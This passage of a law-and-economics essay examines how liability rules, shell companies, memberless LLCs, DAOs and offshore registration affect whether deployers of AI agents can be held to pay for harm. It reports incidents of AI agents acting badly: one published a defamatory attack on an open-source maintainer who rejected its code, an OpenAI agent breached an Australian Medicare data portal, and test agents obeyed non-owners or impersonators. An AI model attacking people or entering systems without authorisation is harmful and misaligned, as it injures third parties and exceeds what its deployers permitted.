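Some of these features could exist in narrow settings. A port could admit only agents whose deployers had registered with it and shown proof of insurance, and it could ban agents that caused trouble. This would give the port leverage over every agent that requests an unloading slot through the normal process, but not over an unregistered deployer's agent that breaks in.

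## Taxis, oil wells, factories and trucks: what strict liability did where firms could stay poor

New York law in the 1960s attributed a driver's carelessness to the car's owner, who had to pay for the harm. The taxi that ran down and severely injured John Walkovszky belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, which owned two taxis. Walkovszky alleged that William Carlton held shares in Seon and nine other two-taxi companies, and that all ten shared their financing, supplies, employees and garage. Each taxi apparently carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required.

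New York's highest court dismissed Walkovszky's claim against Carlton personally by five votes to two, but let him file an amended complaint. The majority opinion in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (Fuld, 1966) accepts that people may form a company specifically to escape personal liability. Judge Fuld reasoned that if few assets and minimum insurance were enough to make an owner personally liable, thousands of drivers who each owned one cab through a company would be liable too. If the $10,000 insurance minimum was too low, the legislature could raise it. He thought the ten companies might have to pay each other's debts if they were really one business. But to hold Carlton liable, Walkovszky had to show that Carlton was running the fleet as a personal business, for example by moving private money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him.

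Suing all ten companies might not have helped much. According to Judge Keating's dissent, their only assets were the taxis, which seemed to be mortgaged, and the owners had continually drained the income. The city's taxi licences were valuable, but creditors couldn't seize them. Keating would have made active shareholders pay if they had given a company too little capital to cover liabilities that were "certain to arise in the ordinary course" of its business. He would have spared owners whose companies couldn't afford more insurance.

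Walkovszky rewrote the complaint to allege that Carlton and the others ran the fleet in their individual capacities, and the New York Appellate Division let the case proceed in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968). A victim with good legal advice can therefore sometimes avoid an early dismissal, but by then Walkovszky had waited about six years.

The arrangement was already in use by 1958, when the New York Supreme Court's *Teller v. Clear Service Co* described a family that had formed 150 taxi companies. Instead of buying insurance, the family filed a bond for each cab that guaranteed up to $5,000 to one injured person. That person could collect the bond and the value of the company's two taxis, worth $2,300 each, for a total of at most $9,600. If each of the 150 companies owned two such taxis, the whole fleet was worth $690,000.

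These cases show that owners split companies up to limit what victims can collect, but we can't tell from them how common this is, whether heavier liability makes it more common, or whether split fleets are driven less safely. Economists have looked for answers in other dangerous industries. Their studies cover several different behaviors that people often group under the label "judgment-proof". New companies may enter a dangerous business with little money, existing companies may split up or pass dangerous work to poor contractors, and companies that are already poor may take less care.

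### Small companies in hazardous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that take years to appear, such as a workplace chemical that eventually causes disease. Large damages give a company a motive to avoid paying, and the delay gives it time to prepare. For example, it can leave the hazardous work to a small separate company, which may be gone by the time workers fall ill.

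The study finds that more small companies entered risky American industries than others between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed. Its best-known estimate is that the wish to evade liability increased the number of small corporations in the US by roughly 20%.

That figure counts companies, so it can't distinguish a large chemical company's spin-off from an independent start-up. Small companies may also have multiplied in hazardous industries for other reasons. The US created national agencies for workplace safety and the environment in 1970, and new rules could have burdened large firms more. The study also didn't measure whether the small companies were more dangerous.

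A study of the petrochemical industry by James Rebitzer bears more directly on safety. It found that major firms commonly left the training and supervision of contract workers to contractors, because doing it themselves could make them liable as employers. The law thus led companies with money and expertise to step back from safety work that they were often better placed to do than the contractors. A control test that rewards deployers for supervising their AI agents less carries the same danger.

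### Oil tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude off Alaska. Shipowners had been strictly liable for spills since the early 1970s, but their liability was capped. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required a tanker's owner to show it could pay at least $10 million, up from $250,000, and let states impose unlimited liability, which most coastal states did. An association of tanker owners warned Congress that large, responsible carriers would give way to single-ship companies with few assets. President George H. W. Bush expressed a similar worry when he signed the law.

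Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that the large oil companies did the opposite. About 20 of them carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped by water within the US in 1989, 62.2% in 1990 and 66.7% by 1996. Brooks compared this with Britain, where liability for spills didn't change much. In 1990, the large companies' domestic tanker shipments rose by 114% in the US and stayed high, while in Britain they rose by 12% and fell back the next year.

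A simple model explains why a rich company might keep dangerous work. Suppose an accident would cost $1,000, and a contractor has only $500. A careful operator has a 1% chance of an accident and a careless one 2%. The oil company can't see how careful the contractor is, and the contractor has too little at stake to be careful. On Brooks' figures, the oil company expects to make $79 by shipping the oil carefully itself. If it hires the contractor, the two together make

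86 − 10q

where q is the chance that a court makes the oil company pay the half of the damages that the contractor can't. Hiring the contractor is worthwhile only while q is below 70%. If the damages double to $2,000, the oil company makes $69 by itself, the joint profit with the contractor becomes 86 − 30q, and the cut-off falls to about 57%. So if there is any chance that the liability will come back to the company that hired the contractor, larger damages make a poor and careless contractor less attractive.

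Oil companies had reason to think they might still be liable if they hired other firms to ship their oil. Some states made the owner of the cargo liable as well as the owner of the ship. Courts had also held companies responsible for contractors whose work they controlled. Chevron and ARCO both cited control over quality or risk as a reason for carrying their own oil.

The timing is odd, however. The act became law in August 1990, yet the large companies' share more than doubled over that calendar year, while their share of the US tanker fleet's capacity stayed at about 30% until 1991. They must have used their own ships much more heavily or operated others' ships, unless part of the jump came from a change in how companies reported who operated a voyage. The fleet figures changed more gradually and are easier to believe. By 1996 the large companies owned 42% of capacity, mainly because independent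 owners' capacity had fallen by about half and the large companies' by about an eighth.

A later doctoral dissertation, *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, supports Brooks and makes a better comparison by using differences between states. Tankers owned by major oil companies were more likely than other tankers to call at ports in states that extended liability to cargo owners, where an oil company would have to pay for a spill anyway and so had more reason to control the ship.

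But a corporate group can keep the work in-house without keeping the group's money at risk. Many oil companies moved their US shipping into separate subsidiaries after the 1990 act, often under names that didn't mention the parent. Exxon's shipping company became Sea-River, though Exxon denied trying to avoid liability, and Texaco took its name off its 31 tankers. Brooks' main measure counts oil carried by such a subsidiary as carried by the oil company, so it would miss this kind of splitting.

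Other figures suggest that ship ownership was splitting up. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the US in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. The new law was less than 18 months old at the end of 1991, so it can't explain most of the rise unless owners moved very fast. Owners did consider quick ways to avoid liability. For at least ten cents a barrel, one Texas oilman offered to own refiners' oil during the voyage and take on the risk of a spill.

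Shipowners also delayed the new financial requirements by filing new applications under the old rules. If a ship changed operators, its owner could file one and keep the lower requirement for up to three more years. The Coast Guard normally received about 124 new applications a month, but in December 1994 it received 615, some of them covering whole fleets.

Even so, the predicted rise in spills didn't happen. According to Brooks, tankers and tank barges spilled an average of about 3.8 million gallons a year from 1980 to 1988, and about 0.8 million from 1991 to 1996. Domestic crude shipments fell by only about a quarter. The 1990 act also required new ships to have double hulls, and oil companies began inspecting the tankers they chartered, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from liability.

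### Factories whose parents gained protection

The strongest evidence that limited liability reduces care comes from American factories. The federal Superfund law makes owners and operators of polluted sites pay for the cleanup. Until 1998, federal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to control it. In others, it was liable only if a court could pierce the corporate veil.

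In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent now has to pay only if a court can pierce the corporate veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting plant. The ruling protected parents in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used this difference as a natural experiment. Its data cover the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with about half the plants in each group. It compared plants with the same parent, and plants that emitted the same chemicals.

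After the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection put more toxic waste into the ground than other plants. The increase was 5–9% of the average value of the study's pollution measure, and about 17% for plants with publicly traded parents. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a regional change in the economy or in attitudes to pollution is a less likely explanation. Releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as releases of other chemicals.

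The plants' output and employment didn't change noticeably, but efforts to make production cleaner, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15–17%. Behaviour changed mostly in the less solvent subsidiaries, as the model of a judgment-proof broker would predict. For a subsidiary that could pay for its own cleanup, it made no difference whether the parent was protected.

Investors seem to have understood that the ruling was valuable to parent companies. After the Supreme Court heard oral arguments, parents with many plants in the affected regions gained about 1% in value relative to other parents. Their subsidiaries became worse at paying bills, and the chance that a plant had a high-risk credit score rose by about a percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Akey and Appel found no clear increase in closures, which were rare.

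The size of the pollution effect is less certain than these results suggest. Nearly 85% of observations had no ground emissions, and zero has no logarithm, so the study added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and count-like) data in finance*, show that estimates from this common method have no natural interpretation and can even have the wrong sign, so the "5–9%" can't be read as a 5–9% increase in pounds of waste.

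Some of the study's other tests avoid the problem because they measure only whether something happened. Among plants with publicly traded parents, the chance of putting any of a given chemical into the ground rose by about three percentage points. Across all subsidiaries the rise was 0.8 points, and in some versions of the test it was not clearly different from zero. The fall in abatement also comes from a yes-or-no measure. The study is good evidence that protected parents invested less in prevention, but weaker evidence of how much extra pollution resulted.

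A newer study offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, each additional layer of companies between parent and plant was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions. But the layers may not have caused the pollution, since companies may add them above plants that would have polluted heavily anyway.

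### Texas oil wells and truckers with new names

The factory study shows what happens when owners have less to lose, and Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examines what happens when they have more. An oil producer has to plug its wells when they run dry, but if it goes bankrupt first, the job falls to the state. In the early 2000s Texas began to require bonds from producers that had operated without them. The blanket bond was $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for up to 99 and $250,000 for more. The issuer of such a bond has reason to check the producer first.

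Boomhower followed producers before and after the requirement took effect. Small producers cut their output and some left the business, while their environmental record improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. The rest had come from wells whose oil was worth less than it cost to produce, including the environmental damage.

This is the clearest evidence that lack of money had been keeping companies in business. If small producers had simply been more efficient, a modest bond wouldn't have driven so many out. It also shows that poor companies took more care once they had more at stake, although part of the improvement came from better operators replacing bad ones. Some careful producers may have been forced out unfairly because they couldn't get a bond on reasonable terms. The study doesn't show rich companies splitting themselves up,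 because most of its small producers weren't parts of larger companies.

A trucking company can easily close and register again under a new name. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on trucking and bus companies that do this, known as "chameleon" carriers. It searched for new applicants that shared details, such as an address or an officer's name, with an older carrier that had a reason to hide, such as a bad safety record. It found 759 such applicants for 2005 and 1,136 for 2010.

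Of the applicants with these features, 18% were later involved in a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of other new applicants. These figures don't adjust for miles driven, and a carrier that re-registers with ten trucks and a full list of customers will drive much further than a beginner with one truck. Matching details also don't prove that a company changed its name to escape its past. The comparison therefore doesn't show that changing names makes carriers drive three times as dangerously, but it still gives regulators a good reason to inspect these carriers first.

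Most of these truckers probably took new names more to escape the regulator than to avoid paying their victims. Federal law requires interstate freight carriers to have liability insurance, usually at least $750,000, so an injured driver could often collect something despite the name change. Under a new name, the truckers could shed the old company's record, including unpaid fines and orders to stop operating. This also hurts customers, because a freight broker that looks up a carrier before hiring it will find no history.

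The table separates what each piece of evidence says about the three kinds of behaviour.

| Evidence | New companies with little money | Existing companies splitting up or renaming | Less care by companies that can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringleb and Wiggins, hazardous industries | More small companies entered | Possibly, but the count can't separate spin-offs from start-ups | Not measured |
| Brooks, oil shipping | Large companies' share rose instead | Work stayed in the group, often in renamed subsidiaries | Spills fell, for several possible reasons |
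| Van ’t Veld and colleagues, tanker ownership | Not measured separately | Single-ship companies' share rose, mostly before the 1990 act | Not measured |
| Akey and Appel, factories | Not measured | Not measured; the subsidiaries already existed | Less abatement and more pollution |
| Boomhower, Texas oil wells | Bonds drove some small producers out | Not measured | Better records once producers had to post bonds |
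| Government Accountability Office, truckers | Not measured | More applicants resembled older carriers | More of them had serious crashes, but not compared per mile |

The evidence is best for the last column. Two studies with reasonable comparison groups found that companies invest less in preventing harm when they don't expect to pay for all of it. There is much weaker evidence that higher liability makes rich companies move into shell companies. It consists mostly of court cases, anecdotes and counts of companies, and the one industry where experts predicted such a move partly did the opposite.

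### What keeps companies from using shells

If a shell were free, every company with a dangerous business would use one. Several pressures limit this, though none of them is reliable.

One pressure on firms is reputation. Lloyd's of London, which insured Exxon, claimed that the company spent $2 billion after the *Exxon Valdez* spill to protect its image, more than the law required. A subsidiary with an unfamiliar name largely escapes this pressure. In the factory study, publicly traded companies responded most to legal protection, even though they usually have better-known names. Akey and Appel trace part of this to managers whose pay rose with the volatility of the company's shares, which rewarded them for taking risks.

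Customers can refuse to deal with a company that couldn't pay for an accident, but they do so mainly when they might have to pay instead. The oil companies that kept chartering independent tankers set up costly inspection programmes because a spill of their oil could bring them lawsuits or bad publicity. A taxi passenger in New York had no practical way to find out that the cab belonged to a two-cab company, and Walkovszky had not chosen the cab.

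Insurers can check companies on everyone's behalf. Almost all tanker owners belong to mutual clubs, in which shipowners insure each other and pay according to their reputation and the age and type of their ships. Members pay for each other's spills, so they have reason to keep out owners who are likely to cause them. After the 1990 act, the clubs threatened to stop covering American voyages, but in 1991 they settled for a small surcharge. Insurers can put this pressure only on companies that need insurance, because the law requires it or because they have assets to protect.

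Lenders are an unreliable check on safety. A bank that would lose its loan in an accident may insist on insurance or inspections, but a secured lender has less reason to, because it is repaid before the victims. Van 't Veld and colleagues argue that investors can favour small companies in a hazardous industry. If an accident bankrupts such a company, the victims bear the losses it cannot pay, so it can raise money more cheaply than a company that would have to pay in full. Competition then pushes the industry towards small firms, unless large ones have an advantage in production or in preventing accidents. They also point out that a company facing possible bankruptcy does best for its owners by paying them its spare cash at once. Keating accused the taxi companies of doing this.

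The last pressure is the value of staying in business. A company with only one ship can still lose that ship, and an ocean-going tanker is worth a great deal. Some large shippers found even that too much to risk in American waters and moved their oil onto small ferry ships. Owners also risk losing future profits, unless they can carry them over to a new company. Truckers who re-registered tried to do this by keeping their trucks, drivers and customers while leaving their record behind.

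### How much of this applies to AI agents

There seems to be no comparable study of companies that deploy AI, so any argument about whether they would use shell companies to avoid liability has to depend on how closely they resemble these older industries.

An AI subsidiary is as cheap to form as a taxi company and can leave victims even less to collect. The companies in the *Teller* case at least owned cars. The freight broker's subsidiary can rent its agent and computing power by the month, so a port terminal may be able to seize only a bank balance, which the owner can keep low. The subsidiary also has no equivalent of the tanker's certificate or the Texas driller's bond unless a law creates one.

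Delay matters less with AI agents. The companies that Ringleb and Wiggins studied could dissolve before anyone fell ill, but a terminal whose scheduling system goes down knows the same day. Some AI harm does surface late, such as years of biased decisions by hiring software, and a short-lived company could be gone by then. More often, the terminal will struggle to find out whose agent caused the outage.

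The factory study seems the most relevant to a rich broker, because it concerns subsidiaries that were already legally separate and measures what happened when their parents became safer from claims. Suppose again that the $20 million broker puts $1 million into a subsidiary that runs the agent, and that an outage costs the terminal $10 million. If q is the chance that a court makes the parent pay the missing $9 million, the owner has an average of

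$1 million + q × $9 million

at stake in each outage. The $200,000 precaution is worthwhile once that sum exceeds $2.5 million, which happens when q is above one in six. The owner would switch the agent off only when q exceeded four in nine. Courts needn't pierce the veil every time to change behaviour, but they would have to do it often enough for owners to expect it. After *Walkovszky*, an owner who keeps proper accounts and doesn't mix personal money with the company's can expect q to be low.

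AI shells could be worse than polluting factories because the cost of monitoring agents rises with the number of agents. A subsidiary that skips monitoring saves money on every extra agent, so it has a reason to run more of them as well as to run them less carefully. Akey and Appel found that protected plants didn't increase production, probably because much of the cost of preventing and cleaning up ground pollution doesn't depend on how much a plant makes.

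The oil companies' example is more encouraging for large businesses considering hiring a thinly funded AI contractor. They would have reason to do the work themselves, or to inspect the contractor, if they expected a court to make them pay any damages the contractor left unpaid. But the usual rule on independent contractors would protect them unless they controlled the work or chose an incompetent contractor. A shipper that hires the broker is currently closer to the position of an oil company in a state that exempted cargo owners from liability.

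Corporate customers could use contracts to apply some of the missing pressure. Large shippers often have the bargaining power to demand an indemnity, a promise to reimburse them if the broker's agent causes them a loss. A subsidiary with $1 million can pay at most $1 million, so a careful shipper would also ask for insurance or a guarantee from the parent company.

Suppose the parent guarantees the shippers' losses, and an outage would cost the shippers $2 million in delayed cargo, in addition to the terminal's $10 million. If the subsidiary's $1 million were split between the shippers and the terminal in proportion to their losses, the shippers would get about $170,000 and the parent would owe them the other $1.83 million. The parent would then have about $2.8 million at stake, enough to make the precautions worthwhile. The guarantee would therefore make an outage less likely for the terminal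 too, even though the terminal had never seen the contract. If an outage happened anyway, the terminal would collect about $830,000 of its $10 million.

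## Anonymous, ownerless and offshore deployments

A port terminal with a claim against the freight broker's subsidiary knows whom to sue. Some deployers are harder to reach because they run an agent under an invented name, through an organisation that claims to have no owner, or from a country whose courts won't help a foreign victim. An attribution rule can still count the agent's acts as theirs, but the victim gains nothing unless someone can identify the deployer, bring it before a court and collect damages from it.

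A deployer that might escape liability has less incentive to take precautions, much as one with few assets does. Suppose the broker can pay for the whole $10 million outage, but the terminal has only a probability r of finding the broker and collecting. The $200,000 precaution cuts the risk of an outage by eight percentage points, so it saves the broker an expected r × $800,000. The broker will take the precaution only if r is above 25%. A broker with $4 million in assets will take it only if r is above 62.5%.

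### An agent whose operator stayed anonymous

The coding agent mentioned earlier, which published an attack on a volunteer in February 2026 for rejecting its code, called itself MJ Rathbun. The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. According to an early post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh collected the agent's public activity records and found that it had worked for 59 hours without a break, publishing the attack eight hours in. That suggested the software was acting by itself, but it did not show who owned it. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, lists the deployer as unknown.

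The operator came forward voluntarily but anonymously six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator calling the project a "social experiment". Two things support the claim to be the operator. The statement appeared on the agent's own blog, so its author controlled that account, and it included a configuration file that matched one the agent had published. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

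The operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several companies so that no one company saw everything it did. Isolation is also good security practice. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) kept their test agents on separate virtual machines so that the agents couldn't reach the owners' personal files. A careful operator may therefore leave fewer clues without meaning to hide.

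An agent's own account of who runs it is poor evidence. The agent MJ Rathbun wrote in a comment that it had deployed itself. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some were vulnerable to people impersonating their owners. So even if a victim identifies the deployer, the deployer could argue that someone else gave the order.

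Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to make GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, hand over the agent's account records. American courts generally require evidence of a valid claim before they identify an anonymous speaker. Even then, the records might lead only to an email address and a rented server. If the operator had run a downloaded model on a home computer, the model's developer would have had no records of its use.

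Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Under a rule that attributes an agent's statements to whoever deploys it, the operator would be the speaker in the first two cases. But a claim that required proof of carelessness would depend on the operator's instructions and messages, which only the operator can supply in full.

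### When the victim doesn't know there was a breach

Shambaugh knew about the attack at once. Four months later, on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved some non-public data, though apparently no patient records, but the government did not find out for nearly three months.

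OpenAI found the breach through a search of its own past activity that it began after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email about 36 hours later. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

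OpenAI is easy to find and can pay, but the agency could not have claimed anything from it before September. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that Anthropic had also disclosed, in July, that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it did not publicly name. In such cases, the chance of tracing deployers depends largely on whether they check their own logs and disclose what they find, and liability alone gives them a reason not to look. Australia now plans to create an AI safety regulator in response to the Medicare breach, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026).

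### A company with no members

Even a company that appears on a public register might have nobody behind it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, explained how this could happen in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is an American type of business whose owners are called members. Its operating agreement, a contract that sets out how the company works, can replace many of the default rules in state law. Bayern's argument relies on a model statute that several states have adopted, and it goes roughly as follows:

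1. An LLC can exist for a time without members. For example, a family's LLC might give the children 30 days to join after the last parent dies.
2. The model statute dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 days in a row.
3. The statute also lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The list includes some other grounds for dissolution but not the 90-day rule, so an operating agreement can apparently remove that rule.
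4. A founder can therefore form an LLC, adopt an operating agreement that puts software in charge and removes the 90-day rule, and then resign as the only member.
5. The LLC can still own property, make contracts and hire a lawyer. Other states generally accept the law of the state where a company was formed on questions about its internal organisation, so one permissive state is enough.

Bayern added that bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank. A program could run a network of vending machines, pay people to refill them, and keep the takings.

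An obvious objection is that no legislature meant to allow this. Bayern concedes that the missing item in the list may be an oversight, and a judge could decide that an LLC needs at least one member. Delaware's statute, which governs many American companies, defines an LLC as having one or more members. But requiring a member may achieve little. In a 2019 post on Oxford Law Blogs, Bayern asked whether a memberless LLC differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously and so have no power. A founder could also keep one nominal member and restrict that person by contract.

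In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), Bayern argued that companies without human controllers are already possible and would be very hard to prevent, because founders can choose from so many jurisdictions and methods. The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted the legal argument in 2018 but found it alarming, partly because such companies would have their greatest advantage in crime. No court appears to have ruled on a memberless LLC. Such a company would also face practical obstacles. For example, American banks generally must identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it.

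An ordinary shell company is more useful than a memberless one to a deployer who wants to make money, because a memberless company has nobody to pay its profits to. If the broker's founder resigned from the company, leaving it without members, the agent's $300,000 a year would stay inside it. The founder could get the money out by charging the company to license the software, but a victim could trace those payments. Bayern expected some people to set up memberless companies anyway, for the technical challenge or to offer a service at cost.

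The founder of an LLC would still be liable for personal carelessness, such as starting an unreasonably dangerous system. Bayern suggested that future laws might hold only the LLC liable for harm caused by its software, to encourage founders to use a proper legal structure. Victims could then sue the LLC, but they would lose their claim against the person who had decided what the software could do.

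A memberless company may also take too little care, however large its assets are. The formula for a judgment-proof company assumes that someone minds losing A. If nobody owns the company, a $10 million judgment may pay the terminal in full without deterring anyone, unless the founder has programmed the software to protect the company's money.

### Blockchain organisations and *Ooki DAO*

Wyoming and the Marshall Islands have passed laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). People join a DAO by holding digital tokens, and they usually vote through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically.

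Wyoming's 2021 statute lets a DAO register as an LLC. The organisation must have at least one member, a registered agent in Wyoming to receive legal papers, and a public identifier for the smart contracts that help to run it. It dissolves if it does nothing for a year. The Marshall Islands' 2022 statute also lets DAOs register as LLCs with a local agent. It requires them to identify people with a large share of the votes, but smaller holders can stay anonymous. So neither statute creates Bayern's memberless company. A victim can serve a lawsuit on the local agent under either statute, but the organisation doesn't have to keep enough money to pay a judgment.

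A DAO's money can also disappear quickly. Some DAOs have a "ragequit" function, which lets a member leave and take a proportional share of the funds. If an agent run by a DAO with $10 million disabled the terminal, the members could empty the account the same afternoon. MetaLeX's *Wyoming's Legal DAO-saster* criticizes Wyoming's bill for not removing the risk that members of such DAOs will be personally liable to creditors if they withdraw money the company needs to pay its debts. That liability would be one of the terminal's few ways to get the money back, though it would have to find each member first.

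Ooki DAO ran a website on which people traded cryptocurrency with borrowed money, and it was not registered as a company anywhere. Its founders had transferred control from their company to the token holders in 2021. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, argued that this structure was meant to be "enforcement proof" and sued the DAO itself in September 2022. The agency had no address for the DAO, so it sent the papers through the website's help chat and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. Judge William Orrick held that this was sufficient because the DAO had actually received notice.

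The judge also had to decide whether a DAO could be a defendant. The commodities statute applies to "any person", which it defines to include associations. Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) explains that the court had already found that the CFTC adequately alleged Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association. Nobody appeared to defend it, perhaps because anyone who did would have become an obvious target. In June 2023 the court entered judgment for the CFTC in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* and imposed a penalty of $643,542.

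The ruling has limited value as a precedent because the DAO had not defended itself, as Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* points out. The most practical part of the order required web hosts and domain registrars to help take the website down, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*. The order did not require anyone to shut down the underlying trading software, which runs on a blockchain. A court could similarly order a host or a model's developer to cut off an anonymous agent. That might stop further harm, but it wouldn't compensate anyone already harmed.

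Users who lost money when a hacker robbed the same trading project, before it took the name Ooki, had some success suing the token holders themselves for negligence. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let them argue that the token holders were partners in a business, which would make each holder personally liable for its debts. Such liability would give wealthy holders a strong reason to demand precautions, but also to register the DAO in Wyoming or the Marshall Islands, where the statutes protect them from its debts.

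### Moving the company, the servers or the customers

Moving an AI company offshore, moving its servers and moving its customers have different costs and legal effects. People who warn that liability will drive AI offshore often don't distinguish between these moves.

| What moves | What it changes | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The company's registration | The law on whether owners must pay the company's debts | The law that applies to the accident |
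| The servers | Where a court must send an order to seize machines or records | Who the deployer is, and where the harm happens |
| The customers | How much income the company has within a victim's reach | Liability for harm the agent still does to people in the country it left |

Suppose the broker registers a subsidiary in the Marshall Islands, and its agent disables the terminal in Rotterdam. A Dutch court would normally apply Dutch law to the accident because the damage happened in the Netherlands. But the offshore registration may make it harder to hold the parent liable, because courts often use the law of the place of registration to decide when owners must pay a company's debts.

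Moving the servers is the easiest step and changes the least. The broker could rent computing power in Singapore within minutes, but the agent would still do its damage in Rotterdam and would still be the broker's. If the broker rented the model from an American developer, the developer could close the account wherever the servers were.

Giving up Dutch customers would reduce the broker's exposure most, but the broker would lose the revenue they bring. As long as Dutch shippers owe the broker money, a Dutch court can order them to pay the terminal instead. If the shippers owe €500,000 in unpaid invoices, the terminal can collect up to that amount in the Netherlands. Someone who uses an agent to trade cryptocurrency or harass strangers has no such invoices. Deployers who do no honest business with the people they might harm therefore lose the least by going offshore.

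### Winning at home and collecting abroad

The Dutch court could hear the terminal's claim because the harm happened in the Netherlands. If the offshore company ignored the summons, the court could enter a default judgment for the full loss, as the American court did against Ooki DAO. But Dutch bailiffs can seize only assets in the Netherlands. To reach assets elsewhere, the terminal would have to ask a court in the country where they are held to enforce the judgment, and the company could move its money while that court was deciding.

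In the US, the terminal might have trouble getting a court to hear its case. Courts generally require that an out-of-state defendant's own conduct connect it to the state. A deployer could argue that it told its agent to find an unloading slot and that the agent chose a terminal in California. If the agent's act counts as the deployer's, the choice of terminal arguably should too, but courts haven't settled this yet.

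The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention requires member countries to enforce many of each other's civil judgments, but it would be little help against a deployer that had no presence in the victim's country and hadn't agreed to its courts' jurisdiction. In an accident case against such a deployer, the treaty covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. A disabled scheduling system may not be tangible property, and the deployer would argue that it acted where it gave the agent its instructions. The treaty excludes defamation, so it wouldn't help someone in Shambaugh's position.

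Fines are harder still to collect, because courts generally won't enforce another country's penalties. In 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million for building its database from people's photographs. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the Netherlands or the EU, and called the decision unenforceable. Although Clearview was a named company with an address and investors, it had no local business that the regulator could easily threaten.

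The EU's product liability directive and the AI LEAD Act are each meant to ensure that someone can be held liable when a foreign developer's product causes harm. Neither does much to hold a foreign deployer liable for using a sound product recklessly.

### Ships with foreign flags

Shipping has faced this problem for decades. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, though most of the owners are based elsewhere. These registries, known as flags of convenience, attract owners with low taxes, light requirements and privacy. Owners can also put each ship in a separate company, which may have no assets except the wreck after a disaster.

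Coastal countries responded by regulating entry to their ports. Under an international treaty on oil pollution, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance and carry a certificate to prove it. Member countries must apply this rule to every such ship that uses their ports, whatever flag it flies. After a spill, victims can claim directly from the insurer, so they don't have to find the owner or enforce a judgment in Liberia. The US isn't a member but has similar rules.

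The tanker *Erika*, for example, broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It flew the Maltese flag and belonged to a Maltese company held through companies in Liberia. Creditors couldn't seize the ship because it had sunk, but its insurer still put up about €13 million, the most the owner owed under the treaty. Most of the remaining compensation came from an international fund that oil importers pay for, and from Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship. The insurance certificate guaranteed victims a first payment, but that payment covered only a small part of the damage.

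If ports required a similar certificate for AI agents, with $10 million of cover, a fair price would be $200,000 a year for an agent with a 2% risk of an outage and $1 million for one with a 10% risk. The broker's offshore subsidiary would then spend $400,000 a year to deploy carefully, including $200,000 on precautions, or $1 million to deploy carelessly. Since the agent earns only $300,000, the subsidiary would leave it off wherever it was registered, as a rich broker would under strict liability. This assumes the insurer could tell a careful deployer from a careless one, which insurers of office agents can't yet do reliably.

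A tanker has to enter a port to deliver its oil, where inspectors can check its certificates, but an agent can reach a terminal's computers from anywhere without showing one. Some ships avoid these checks too. Since 2022, many old tankers carrying Russian oil have sailed past European coasts with doubtful insurance. They don't call at European ports, so inspectors there never see their papers, but a spill could still reach the beaches. Similarly, an agent that breaks into a system instead of asking for access avoids the checks and can still cause harm.

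### Whether deployers have moved

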